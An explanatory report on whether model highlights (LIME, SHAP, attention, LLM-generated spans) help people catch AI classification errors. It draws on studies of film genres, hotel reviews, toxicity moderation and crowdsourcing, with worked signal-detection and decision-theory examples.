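# Do misleading or irrelevant AI highlights help people catch AI errors?

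## What model highlights are and how error detection is measured

A highlight is a mark on part of a text that software presents as the basis of its output or the evidence for it. Programs that label documents, use a file to answer questions, or flag posts for removal can produce highlights. Often a person then accepts or rejects the program's output.

Suppose a hotel sorts its guest reviews with a classifier, a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set. One review reads: "Posted from my phone. We waited forty minutes for breakfast. The staff could not have been kinder, and I would stay again." The classifier labels the review negative, and the screen highlights the sentence about breakfast in yellow. An employee must then accept or reject the label. The label is wrong, since the guest was clearly happy overall. But the highlighted sentence is a real complaint, and an employee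 with two hundred reviews left may read it, find it negative, and accept the label.

Experiments in annotation, moderation, question answering and medicine bear on whether someone would catch an AI's mistake with no highlight, or with a highlight on irrelevant text such as "Posted from my phone". Interpreting the results requires knowing where the highlights came from and what counted as catching an error.

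### Where highlights come from

One family of methods scores each word by its influence on the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this without access to the classifier's internals. LIME makes many copies of the text with words deleted at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and records the probability of the label. It then chooses a weight for each word so that the weights of the words left in a copy add up as closely as possible to the classifier's probability for that copy. It does this by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the altered copies z, where f(z) is the classifier's probability, g(z) is the estimate from the word weights, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. LIME limits how many words can receive a weight so that the result is short enough to read, and those words become the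 highlight.

Other word-scoring methods work backwards through the model's computation. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) applied two of these methods to open-weight language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On news articles about forced labour, the methods typically gave high scores to "Reuters", "CNN" and "By", and to formatting markers that the model needs to identify the start of a text.

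A coarser method scores sentences one at a time. The developer trains a classifier on whole documents, then runs it on each sentence as if that sentence were the whole document. If P is the probability of the label for the sentence alone, the score is

max(0, P − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with P = 0.8 scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and a sentence with P at 0.5 or below scores zero. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, used this formula with simple logistic regression classifiers in a study of film genres. They sorted the scores into five levels of colour, which would put 0.6 in the middle level. Sentences that count against the label score zero and get no colour, so the highlights show reviewers only evidence for the label. Reviewers have to find any evidence against it in the unmarked text.

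The third way is to ask a large language model to identify its evidence. The model has no built-in way to highlight text, so it has to identify the relevant parts by writing more text. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, sorted the methods for doing this into three groups. The model can copy out the whole input with tags around the relevant parts, quote those parts and leave ordinary software to search for them, or give their numerical positions. Models tend to correct typos and capitalization as they copy, so a quote may not match the source. A short quote may also occur more than once in the document. Numerical positions can be wrong because models count badly. On tasks such as finding names and translation errors, Semin and colleagues found tagging the most robust choice. They also built a version of quoting that prevents mismatches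 by letting the model write only strings that occur in the input.

A clerical error can put a highlight in the wrong place, whether or not the answer is correct. Even an exact quote is generated text, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the quoted passage had any connection to the answer.

### Plausible highlights and faithful highlights

A highlight is plausible if it marks what a person would expect to matter, and faithful if it marks what influenced the output. It can be either one without the other.

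Researchers measure plausibility and faithfulness differently. For plausibility, Brandl and Eberle compared the words that a model marked with the words that human annotators marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement mostly fell between 0.4 and 0.6 on short English film reviews and between 0.12 and 0.24 on claims about climate change. For faithfulness, they masked the marked words and measured how far the model's preference for its answer dropped. The words that models marked did at least as well on this test as the words that people marked. Another test, called sufficiency, keeps only the marked text and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) applied it to passages that medical experts had marked in reports on cancer patients. Expert marks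 are plausible almost by definition, but a classifier may well have relied on something else.

Brandl and Eberle scored highlights only where the model had answered correctly. A reviewer looking for errors needs to know what highlights look like when the model is wrong, and that can't be inferred from high plausibility on correct answers.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an invented example of how misleading a highlight can be. A film review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part of the system picks out words, and the second assigns a label from those words alone. The system wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed". The first part had learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it had in effect already chosen the label. It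 passed along "disappointed" because its training rewarded picking the kind of word that people mark. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" flips the label to positive. The highlight counts as faithful by the usual technical standard, since the second part saw nothing else, but it hides the reason for the label and makes a prejudice look like an innocent misreading.

The reviewer can judge a highlight's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness. For this reason, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warned against conflating the two, and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

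### Right and wrong outputs, plausible and implausible highlights

Four situations are possible, depending on whether the output is correct and how the highlight looks. All four can occur with the hotel review, whose correct label is positive.

| Label | Highlighted text | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "I would stay again" | Right output, plausible highlight |
| Positive | "Posted from my phone" | Right output, implausible highlight |
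| Negative | "We waited forty minutes for breakfast" | Wrong output, plausible highlight |
| Negative | "Posted from my phone" | Wrong output, implausible highlight |

The breakfast highlight is misleading because it marks text that appears to support a wrong output. "Posted from my phone" is an irrelevant highlight, because any competent reader sees that it has no bearing on whether the guest was satisfied. Some implausible highlights are neither misleading nor irrelevant. For example, if the label is negative and the highlight falls on "I would stay again", the marked text is relevant but contradicts the label, which should make this kind of highlight the easiest to act on.

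An irrelevant highlight is easy to recognise but hard to draw a conclusion from, because it can appear with a correct label as well as a wrong one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. Yet the classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the word was a good predictor within that collection. A reviewer who rejected every label with "Posting" highlighted would have thrown out mostly correct labels, though she would have been right to distrust the classifier on messages from anywhere else.

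A reviewer needs highlights to look wrong more often when the output is wrong than when it is right. The difference between those two rates is the diagnostic value of the highlights. In a hypothetical case where highlights look wrong beside 60% of wrong labels and 15% of right ones, the difference is 45 percentage points, which is very useful to a reviewer who pays attention to the highlights. If both rates are 30%, an odd-looking highlight carries no information about whether the label is right. Misleading highlights also lower the diagnostic value, because each one looks fine beside a wrong output.

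### What people want from a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three uses of highlights. In a dispute, someone contests a decision, for instance in a legal setting, by arguing either that the model failed to use a passage it should have used or that the highlighted passage should have led to a different result. In debugging, a developer checks whether the model used the wrong part of the text or used the right part but produced the wrong answer from it, because the two faults need different fixes. In advice, the user does not know the correct answer. She may accept the model's output and learn from the highlighted passage, or she may trust the output more or less depending on whether the highlight falls where she expected.

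The hotel employee is mostly like someone taking advice, though she has the full text and could work out the answer alone. A highlight on header debris helps the developer by revealing a flaw in the training data, but it gives the employee at best a hint about one label. Evidence that highlights help people debug models is therefore only weak evidence that they help people review outputs.

### Counting caught errors

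Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 outputs, 50 right and 50 wrong. Reviewer A accepts 40 of the right outputs and 30 of the wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 30 of the right outputs and 20 of the wrong ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (error detection) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Right outputs rejected (wrongful rejection) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
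| All outputs accepted (agreement rate) | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

A and B have the same accuracy. B catches 30 errors to A's 20, but also wrongly rejects 20 correct outputs to A's 10. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error does. B is no better than A at telling errors from correct outputs and simply rejects more of both. A reviewer who caught 30 errors while wrongly rejecting only 10 correct outputs would be a real improvement, with an accuracy of 70%.

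The 30 wrong outputs that A accepted may reflect overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output because the model gave it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They found that 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. Eight reported the agreement rate, which on its own does not distinguish accepting correct advice from accepting wrong advice. If an experiment reported overreliance but not rejections of correct advice, B would look clearly better than A.

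Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as the way to keep discrimination and suspicion apart. The theory describes any detector with two numbers. Write H for the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F for the share of right outputs that she rejects, and let Z convert a share into its position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0. Then, using the formulas given by Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*:

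- sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), which rises as the reviewer gets better at telling wrong outputs from right ones
- criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)], which falls as she becomes readier to reject

Reviewer A has a sensitivity of about 0.59 and Reviewer B about 0.51, so B is, if anything, slightly worse at telling errors from correct outputs. Their criteria are about 0.55 and 0, so they differ almost entirely in how readily they reject outputs, with B rejecting more readily. The imagined reviewer who catches 30 errors and wrongly rejects 10 correct outputs has a sensitivity of about 1.1.

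People's decision thresholds can shift without a significant change in accuracy. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of them saw recommendations, generated in advance by GPT-4, that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The estimated shift was largest in the group whose recommendations came with explanations. A "hit" in that study was spotting a theme, not an AI error, so the study shows that thresholds move but gives little evidence of which way they would move when people review AI output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of single accuracy scores in tests where language models, not people, do the checking, because a checker that rejects more may only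 be more suspicious.

Experimenters often make half the outputs wrong, as Qu and colleagues did, which makes suspicion look more useful than it would if errors were rare. If A and B behaved exactly as before but reviewed 1,000 outputs of which only 50 were wrong, A would catch 20 errors and wrongly reject 190 correct outputs, for an accuracy of 78%. B would catch 30 errors and wrongly reject 380 correct outputs, for an accuracy of 60%. Someone who accepted everything without reading would score 95% and catch no errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches the corresponding result in a model of people taking advice from AI. In that model, leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

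Even a full set of rates doesn't show why a reviewer accepted a wrong label. The highlight may have misled the reviewer, or the reviewer may have misread the text and would have chosen the same label alone. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 addressed this by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In a review task, people usually see the label and the highlight together, so measuring the highlight's effect requires a comparison with other reviewers, or the same reviewers on other texts, who see the label without a highlight.

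## When an irrelevant highlight exposes a wrong prediction

One of the plot summaries in Qu and colleagues' study of film genres contains the sentence "Leonard Hoffman is an L.A. insurance agent with a problem on his hands." The classifier wrongly labelled the film Crime, and the interface marked that sentence as the strongest evidence for the label. Qu and colleagues think the word "agent" was probably responsible. Their classifiers counted words without regard to context, so "agent" added the same amount to the Crime score whether it referred to an insurance agent or a secret agent.

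This highlight lets a reader find the mistake quickly. The classifier relied on a word that is often associated with crime films but is irrelevant to this one, and the highlight marks the sentence containing that word. The reader sees that selling insurance is not a crime, concludes that the label is unsupported, and rejects it. Without the highlight, she would have had to read the whole summary looking for a crime.

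Any of these steps can fail. The highlight may mark something other than what the classifier used. The reader may not look at it, or may persuade herself that it is good evidence, reasoning that a man with "a problem on his hands" might have a blackmailer. Even if the marked sentence is plainly bad evidence, the label may still be right because of something later in the summary. What the reader should do about an odd highlight depends on how often the label is right anyway.

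### Rejecting versus rereading

In an invented example, a yes/no model is right on 80 of 100 items, and its highlights look wrong on 60% of its wrong outputs (12) and 10% of its right ones (8). Of these 20 outputs, 60% are wrong, compared with 20% of all outputs. A reviewer who overruled the model on these 20 and accepted the rest would correct 12 errors and introduce 8, raising accuracy from 80% to 84%.

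If highlights look wrong on 30% of wrong and right outputs alike, that makes 6 wrong outputs and 24 right ones. The error rate among those 30 outputs is 20%, the same as before. Overruling all 30 would correct 6 errors and introduce 24, reducing accuracy to 62%.

In general, write a for the model's accuracy, w for the rate at which highlights look wrong on wrong outputs, and r for the rate on right outputs. Overruling corrects a share (1 − a) × w of all items and spoils a share a × r. It therefore pays only when

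w / r > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is 4 for a model with 80% accuracy and 19 for a model with 95% accuracy. At 95% accuracy, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of odd highlights among correct outputs produces a large number.

| Model accuracy | Highlight looks wrong on wrong / right outputs | Chance of error when it looks wrong | Accuracy after overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
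| 80% | 60% / 10% | 60% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% / 20% | 43% | 76% |
| 80% | 30% / 30% | 20% | 62% |
| 95% | 60% / 10% | 24% | 88.5% |

The diagnostic value is 50 percentage points for both the 80% model in the top row and the 95% model in the bottom row, yet overruling helps with the 80% model and does harm with the 95% model. With the 95% model, an odd highlight raises the chance of error from 5% to 24%, so about three in four of the outputs with odd highlights are still correct.

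Even when an odd highlight is a bad reason to reject a prediction, it can be a good reason for the reviewer to reread the text and decide for herself. Rereading improves accuracy whenever she is right more often than the model on those items. The 95% model is right on 76% of the items with odd highlights. If she rereads those items, which are 12 or 13 in every 100, and gets 90% of them right, overall accuracy rises to about 97%.

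The condition assumes that a missed error and a wrongful rejection do equal harm. If a missed error is five times as bad, the ratio needed for the 95% model drops from 19 to 3.8, and rejecting every prediction with an irrelevant highlight becomes worthwhile. The condition also assumes that there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting one gives the reviewer the other, but someone who rejects Crime from a list of 16 genres still doesn't know the film's genre.

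### What a highlight is worth to someone who has the text

The same reasoning appears in a more general form in decision theory. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proposed valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. Their ideal decision-maker knows how often each signal occurs with each true state of the world. R(V) is her average score when she sees a signal V and takes the best action given what she saw. R(∅) is her average score when she sees no signal and always takes the one action that scores best on average. The value of V is R(V) − R(∅).

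Suppose she knows only the 80% model's output for each item and whether the highlight looks wrong. Accepting every output scores 80%. If highlights look wrong for 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, she can score 84% by rejecting the outputs whose highlights look wrong. If both rates are 30%, the highlights don't help and she ignores them. With the 95% model, they don't help even at 60% and 10%. An odd highlight makes an error nearly five times as likely, but accepting is still the better of her two options. If she can also reread, the highlights help again because she can use them to choose which items to reread.

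A real reviewer usually has the text too, and here Guo and colleagues prove a result that sounds discouraging. If software computes the explanation from the input and the output, then

R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output)

An ideal reader who already has the input and the output gains nothing from the explanation. The proof uses David Blackwell's theorem that a signal that can be derived from another cannot be more informative than the original. For the same reason, the model's output is redundant if the reader has all the information the model had. An employee who read every hotel review with perfect attention and judgement would need neither the classifier nor its highlights.

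Any benefit must therefore come from the reader's limitations. Guo and colleagues describe a reader who takes in only a degraded version of the input and finds the explanation easier to use than the input itself. Someone skimming a plot summary fits this description, since one sentence about insurance is easier to judge than forty sentences of plot. They also describe a reader who forms the right belief but sometimes takes the wrong action. They advise having people do the task without explanations before testing any explanations, to see how much useful information people fail to extract on their own.

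Guo and colleagues applied this framework to two earlier experiments on text. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlights on random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights can't expose a bad cue, so something else produced that gain, and it may also have produced much of the gain from LIME. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. None of the four types of explanation changed average accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, and people were already using most of the information the explanations offered.

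An experiment that compares highlights only with no highlights can't show whether people noticed the model relying on a bad cue or benefited in some other way. Adding a group that sees random highlights can separate these explanations, but few of the studies cited as evidence for the first include such a group.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known demonstration comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They chose 20 training images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from Inception, an image network Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

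The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that had counted towards the prediction, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

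| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Almost all the students understood the flaw after seeing the explanations. But many had already suspected it, and those who named snow beforehand had named other patterns as well. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the change could have come from a second look at the ten photographs, two of which had visibly wrong labels.

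The students were judging the classifier as a whole, and nobody measured whether they would have rejected the incorrect labels and kept the correct ones. If the ten photographs were evenly split between the two animals, the classifier labeled five of them "wolf" and was right about four. Suppose LIME marked snow in all five of those pictures. Snow would then have been marked in one of the two wrong outputs and four of the eight right ones, which is 50% of each, so it would not have helped to tell them apart. A reviewer who rejected every label with snow marked would have gone from eight correct answers to five, even though she had correctly identified what was wrong with the classifier.

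The other human experiments in the LIME paper also concern whole models. Crowd workers compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers with a version trained without many of the misleading features. The header-reliant version scored higher on the newsgroup test messages (94.0% vs. 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of religious web pages (57.3% vs. 69.0%). Workers who saw six documents with up to six marked words each were good at choosing the version that did better on the web pages. In another experiment, workers with no machine learning background crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and classifiers retrained without those words did better on the web pages. In both experiments, people recognised bad cues and used that knowledge to choose or improve a classifier.

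Ribeiro and colleagues tested trust in individual predictions, but with simulated users. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A prediction that is untrustworthy by this definition can still be correct, so even a perfect score would not show that anyone could identify the wrong predictions.

A larger follow-up included the comparison groups that the husky study lacked. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 crowd workers to test several methods for marking the important parts of an image. Participants studied photographs alongside a model's predictions, then tried to predict the model's output on new, unmarked photographs. Separate groups trained with marks from one of the methods, with no marks, or with marks on visually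 striking areas, chosen without reference to the model.

In the last of three sessions with a biased husky-and-wolf classifier, people who had trained without marks predicted its output correctly 62.9% of the time. People who had trained with marks from Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions of an image raised the score for a label, reached 84.1%. Those who had trained with the uninformative marks reached 61.4%, so the benefit depended on what the marks showed.

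But on a set of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, none of the methods beat training without marks. The model had misclassified half of these pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same experiment, with no statistically significant difference across the groups. The husky classifier had one recurring flaw that people could learn from examples, whereas the ImageNet model was much better and its mistakes had less in common. The ImageNet case is closer to what a reviewer of a reasonably good system faces, although predicting a model's output is not the same task as catching its errors.

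### Catching wrong film genres

Qu and colleagues measured the decisions that matter for error detection. They recruited 200 crowd workers and showed each of them 40 plot summaries. The classifiers had assigned each film two or three genres, and the worker had to say whether all of them were correct. Every worker used four interfaces for ten films each:

- the summary and the predicted genres, with no aid
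- the same, with a confidence value from 0% to 100% for each genre
- the same, with sentence highlights that appeared when the worker clicked on a genre
- the same, with both confidence values and highlights

In every set of ten films, five had only correct genres and five had at least one wrong genre. Workers knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. Four workers judged each set, every one with a different interface, and Qu and colleagues rotated the order of the interfaces so that practice and fatigue would affect all the interfaces equally. Each of the 16 genres had its own classifier, and some classifiers were poor. The hardest genres were World Cinema, Fantasy, Mystery and Period Piece.

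Qu and colleagues reported accuracy, the agreement rate, and the share of correct outputs that workers accepted. Because exactly half the outputs were wrong, these figures are enough to calculate the share of wrong outputs that workers rejected. With no aid, workers accepted 73.3% of all outputs and 81.0% of the correct ones. They therefore accepted 2 × 73.3 − 81.0 = 65.6% of the wrong outputs and rejected the other 34.4%.

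| Interface | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Error detection | Wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 57.7% | 73.3% | 34.4% | 19.0% |
| Confidence values | 57.7% | 74.3% | 33.4% | 18.0% |
| Highlights | 60.4% | 69.7% | 40.6% | 20.0% |
| Both | 62.2% | 71.0% | 41.1% | 16.9% |

Error detection rose from about 34% with no aid to about 41% with highlights, whether or not confidence values were also shown. Confidence values alone did not improve it. With highlights alone, people agreed with the system significantly less often than with no aid, but they were not significantly more accurate. Showing highlights and confidence values together did significantly improve accuracy over no aid. Qu and colleagues note that earlier studies, including a 2020 experiment on toxic comments by Carton, Mei and Resnick, had also found that people agreed less with a system that displayed highlights but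 were no more accurate.

The improvement seems to come partly from people being better at telling correct labels from wrong ones and partly from greater suspicion. Signal detection formulas applied to the average rates give a sensitivity of about 0.48 with no aid, 0.60 with highlights, and 0.73 with highlights and confidence values. The criterion is about 0.64, 0.54 and 0.59 respectively, so people who saw only highlights were more willing to reject labels than people with no aid. These figures are rough because they come from averages over all the workers, but they suggest that confidence values mainly helped people avoid rejecting correct labels once highlights had made them more critical.

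Qu and colleagues suggest that people use confidence values to decide how closely to read the highlights. In their view, a glance at the highlighted sentences is enough to check a genre with high confidence, while low confidence prompts people to look harder. Consistent with this, when workers could see confidence values, they spread their attention less evenly across the genres and spent more of their highlighting time on particular ones.

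Workers took about 45 seconds per film with every interface, and reported less difficulty and a lighter workload with highlights. They kept the highlighting switched on about 61% of the time. Even with both aids, they accepted about 59% of the wrong outputs, and 40% of the outputs they accepted were wrong.

If only 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong and people behaved as they did in this study, people shown highlights alone would catch about 3 more errors than people with no aid, but they would also wrongly reject roughly 10 more correct outputs. People given both aids would also catch about 3 more errors than people with no aid, and they would wrongly reject about 20 fewer correct outputs. That drop in wrongful rejections may well be noise, though, because the interface had no significant effect on how many correct outputs people accepted.

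It is hard to say how much of this came from people noticing bad highlights. Qu and colleagues did not record which highlights looked irrelevant or compare how people responded to them, and the insurance agent is one example they chose to explain the result. The study also had no random highlights. The interface made a significantly larger difference in only one genre, Period Piece, where accuracy was 38.1% with no aid and 51.1% with highlights. Qu and colleagues suggest that the highlighted sentences taught people what a period piece is. That would help a reviewer, but it is different from noticing bad evidence. With 16 genres tested, the one significant result could also be due to chance.

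### False alarms in comment moderation

The insurance agent highlight worked as a warning because the marked sentence had so little to do with crime. But in content moderation, the words that trigger a false alarm are often ones a moderator would look for too. In *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined what highlights look like when a toxicity classifier makes a mistake. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 94% of them correctly, but wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments and missed 120 toxic ones.

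They then scored each word's influence with two methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. SHAP estimates each word's contribution to the prediction using a game-theory method for dividing credit among players. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. On false alarms, the scores tended to concentrate on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term, in a comment that was not abusive in context. On correctly flagged comments, several words together supported the label. On toxic comments that the model missed, the scores were weak and spread out.

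If that pattern is reliable, a moderator could learn to check the rest of the comment again when a flag rests on one word. But a lone swear word looks relevant in a way that the insurance agent doesn't, and a moderator in a hurry might take it as confirmation that the comment is toxic.

Dhara and Sheth analysed the model's output and did not test reviewers, so their work can't show whether moderators would notice the pattern or what they would do about it. It also can't supply the two rates needed to calculate diagnostic value, because they chose representative examples, favouring confident predictions, and did not count how often a correct flag also rested on a single word. In their example of a correctly flagged comment, SHAP gave most of the weight to a few insulting words.

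An odd highlight is much more likely to help a moderator spot a harmless comment that was wrongly flagged than a toxic one that slipped through. In their totals, the classifier flagged 314 comments, of which 196 were toxic and 118 were not. Suppose a moderator reviews only the flagged comments and overrules the classifier whenever the highlights look wrong. This fixes more errors than it creates if highlights look wrong more than 196/118, or about 1.7, times as often on false alarms as on correct flags. The classifier passed 3,566 harmless comments and 120 toxic ones. For the same approach to work on these, highlights would have to look wrong about 30 times as often on the toxic comments as on the harmless ones. That would be unlikely under any conditions, and it is even less likely here because the highlights on a missed insult are faint and scattered across the comment.

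### When the highlighting method is at fault

All of this assumes that the highlight marks what the model used. If it doesn't, a strange highlight may come from a fault in the highlighting method, and the model may have based its output on good evidence.

Researchers usually don't know what a model relied on, so they can't check directly whether a highlight marks it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) got around this by controlling which words predicted the label. They gave each beer review a random label, positive or negative, so that the reviewer's opinion no longer predicted the label. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labelled positive, and to "a" in the reviews labelled negative. A model trained on the altered reviews reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the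 articles, so a correct highlight had to fall on them.

One of the methods tested was attention, the weights that some neural networks use to combine information from different words. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention in the initial test, barely more than if attention were spread at random. A reader looking at those weights would have had almost no chance of finding out what the model was doing.

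Zhou and colleagues also tested systems that select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These did much better, and nearly always selected the articles. The researchers then made the test harder by having the articles match the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, every article was the same randomly chosen word. The systems now sometimes selected these useless articles and missed the informative ones, especially when the selection step was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for choices that turn out well. The classifier received the useless articles, but using them would not have improved its predictions.

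Methods for images had similar trouble. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on bird photographs where only a planted flaw, such as a watermark or a blurred area, predicted the label. The methods should have put all of the weight on the altered area, but SHAP, the best of the five, put an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image. The methods were often better at marking a watermark that was present than at showing that the model had relied on its absence. When the model answers "no" because a watermark is missing, there may be nothing in the picture to mark, so the highlights could easily mislead a reviewer about the reason.

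A highlighting method's settings matter as well as the choice of method. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted words and short word sequences as shortcuts in text classifiers and tested whether four common methods ranked them at the top. Some versions that earlier work had dismissed as inferior found the shortcuts better than their intended replacements.

These faults push the two rates closer together. In the invented example, suppose an accurate highlighting method produces highlights that look wrong on 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. A faulty version replaces half of them with highlights that are unrelated to the model's reasons and look wrong 40% of the time, whether the output is right or wrong. The rates become 50% and 25%, so their ratio falls from 6 to 2. For the 80% model, overruling every output whose highlight looks wrong now cuts accuracy to 70% instead of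 raising it to 84%. The reviewer can't tell from any single highlight which version she has.

People can also mistake an accurate highlight for a malfunction. A highlight on "the" in a beer review looks wrong, but in the altered reviews it would have correctly shown what the model relied on, and that model was nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before using a highlighting method on a real model. Developers would train a model that has to rely on features they already know, then check that the method highlights those features.

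## How highlights change what reviewers read

A highlight can affect a review before the reviewer has formed any opinion of the model, because it changes what she reads. Readers look at marked text first, and a busy reader may not read much else. The hotel employee who reads only the highlighted sentence about breakfast before clicking accept misses the praise for the staff that shows the label is wrong. In interviews, some reviewers have described this habit of skipping unmarked sentences.

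Distrusting the classifier only partly protects the reviewer. Even if she ignores its label, she still has to base her decision on the complaint she has read.

In an invented example, she rejects the wrong label 90% of the time if she has read the sentence about the staff and 20% of the time if she hasn't. If p is the chance that she reads it, her error detection is

0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

With no highlight and p = 0.9, she catches 83% of such errors. If the highlight lowers p to 0.6, she catches 62%. If she is suspicious and rejects half the labels she hasn't checked properly, she would catch 74%, but she would also reject correct labels at the same rate. To return to 83% without rejecting those correct labels, she has to read more.

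Highlights change what reviewers read whether or not the screen shows a model's answer. Showing people highlights without the answer is therefore a good way to study this effect, because they have no answer to defer to.

### Highlights without a label

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, ran the largest experiment of this kind. Crowd workers answered one of three yes/no questions about a series of documents:

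- whether the abstract of a scientific paper described a study involving people aged 60 or over (135 abstracts)
- whether an abstract described a study involving technology for online social interaction (150 abstracts)
- whether an Amazon review was about a book (400 reviews, half of them about books)

To get highlights of varying quality, Ramírez and colleagues first had crowd workers answer the questions and mark the text that supported their answers. Two researchers then sorted the resulting 2,722 highlights into four grades. A "bad" highlight could lead a reader to the wrong answer, and a "neutral" one gave no information either way. A "suboptimal" highlight could help, although the document contained a better passage, and a "good" one held enough information for the right decision. In this report's terms, bad highlights are close to misleading ones, and neutral highlights are close to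 irrelevant ones.

In the main experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements. One group saw no highlights. Four groups saw useful highlights (good or suboptimal) on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of their documents, and bad or neutral ones on the rest. A sixth group saw all the highlights for each document combined, with stronger colour on words that more people had marked. Workers were told only that highlighting might make the task easier.

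| Question | Median accuracy, no highlights | Median accuracy, all useful | Median time, no highlights | Median time, fastest highlight group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 67% | 78% | 12.75 s | 12.41 s (combined) |
| Social technology | 67% | 67% | 32.52 s | 18.51 s (0% useful) |
| Books | 94% | 94% | 15.62 s | 9.45 s (100% useful) |

Highlights cut the time workers took by up to 43% on the social technology question and 40% on the books question, but barely reduced it on the older adults question, where workers could already scan for an age. They did not significantly improve accuracy on any question. Accuracy rose 11 points on the older adults question, but it varied so much between workers that the six groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.51).

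Poor highlights lowered accuracy, but the evidence is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On the social technology question, workers who saw only poor highlights were significantly less accurate than those who saw only useful ones, but not significantly less accurate than those who saw none. On books, the 33% group did significantly worse than every other group, including the one with no highlights. Across three questions, this is the only significant evidence that poor highlights are worse than none.

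Splitting the results by the grade of the highlight shows the size of the harm more clearly. Ramírez and colleagues did this for the social technology question using F1, a score from 0 to 1. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and R is the share of true "yes" documents that workers found. With no highlights, the score was 0.717.

| Grade of highlight | 0% useful group | 33% useful group | 66% useful group | 100% useful group |
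|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.551 | – |
| Neutral | 0.700 | 0.685 | 0.681 | – |
| Suboptimal | – | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.710 |
| Good | – | 0.731 | 0.725 | 0.744 |

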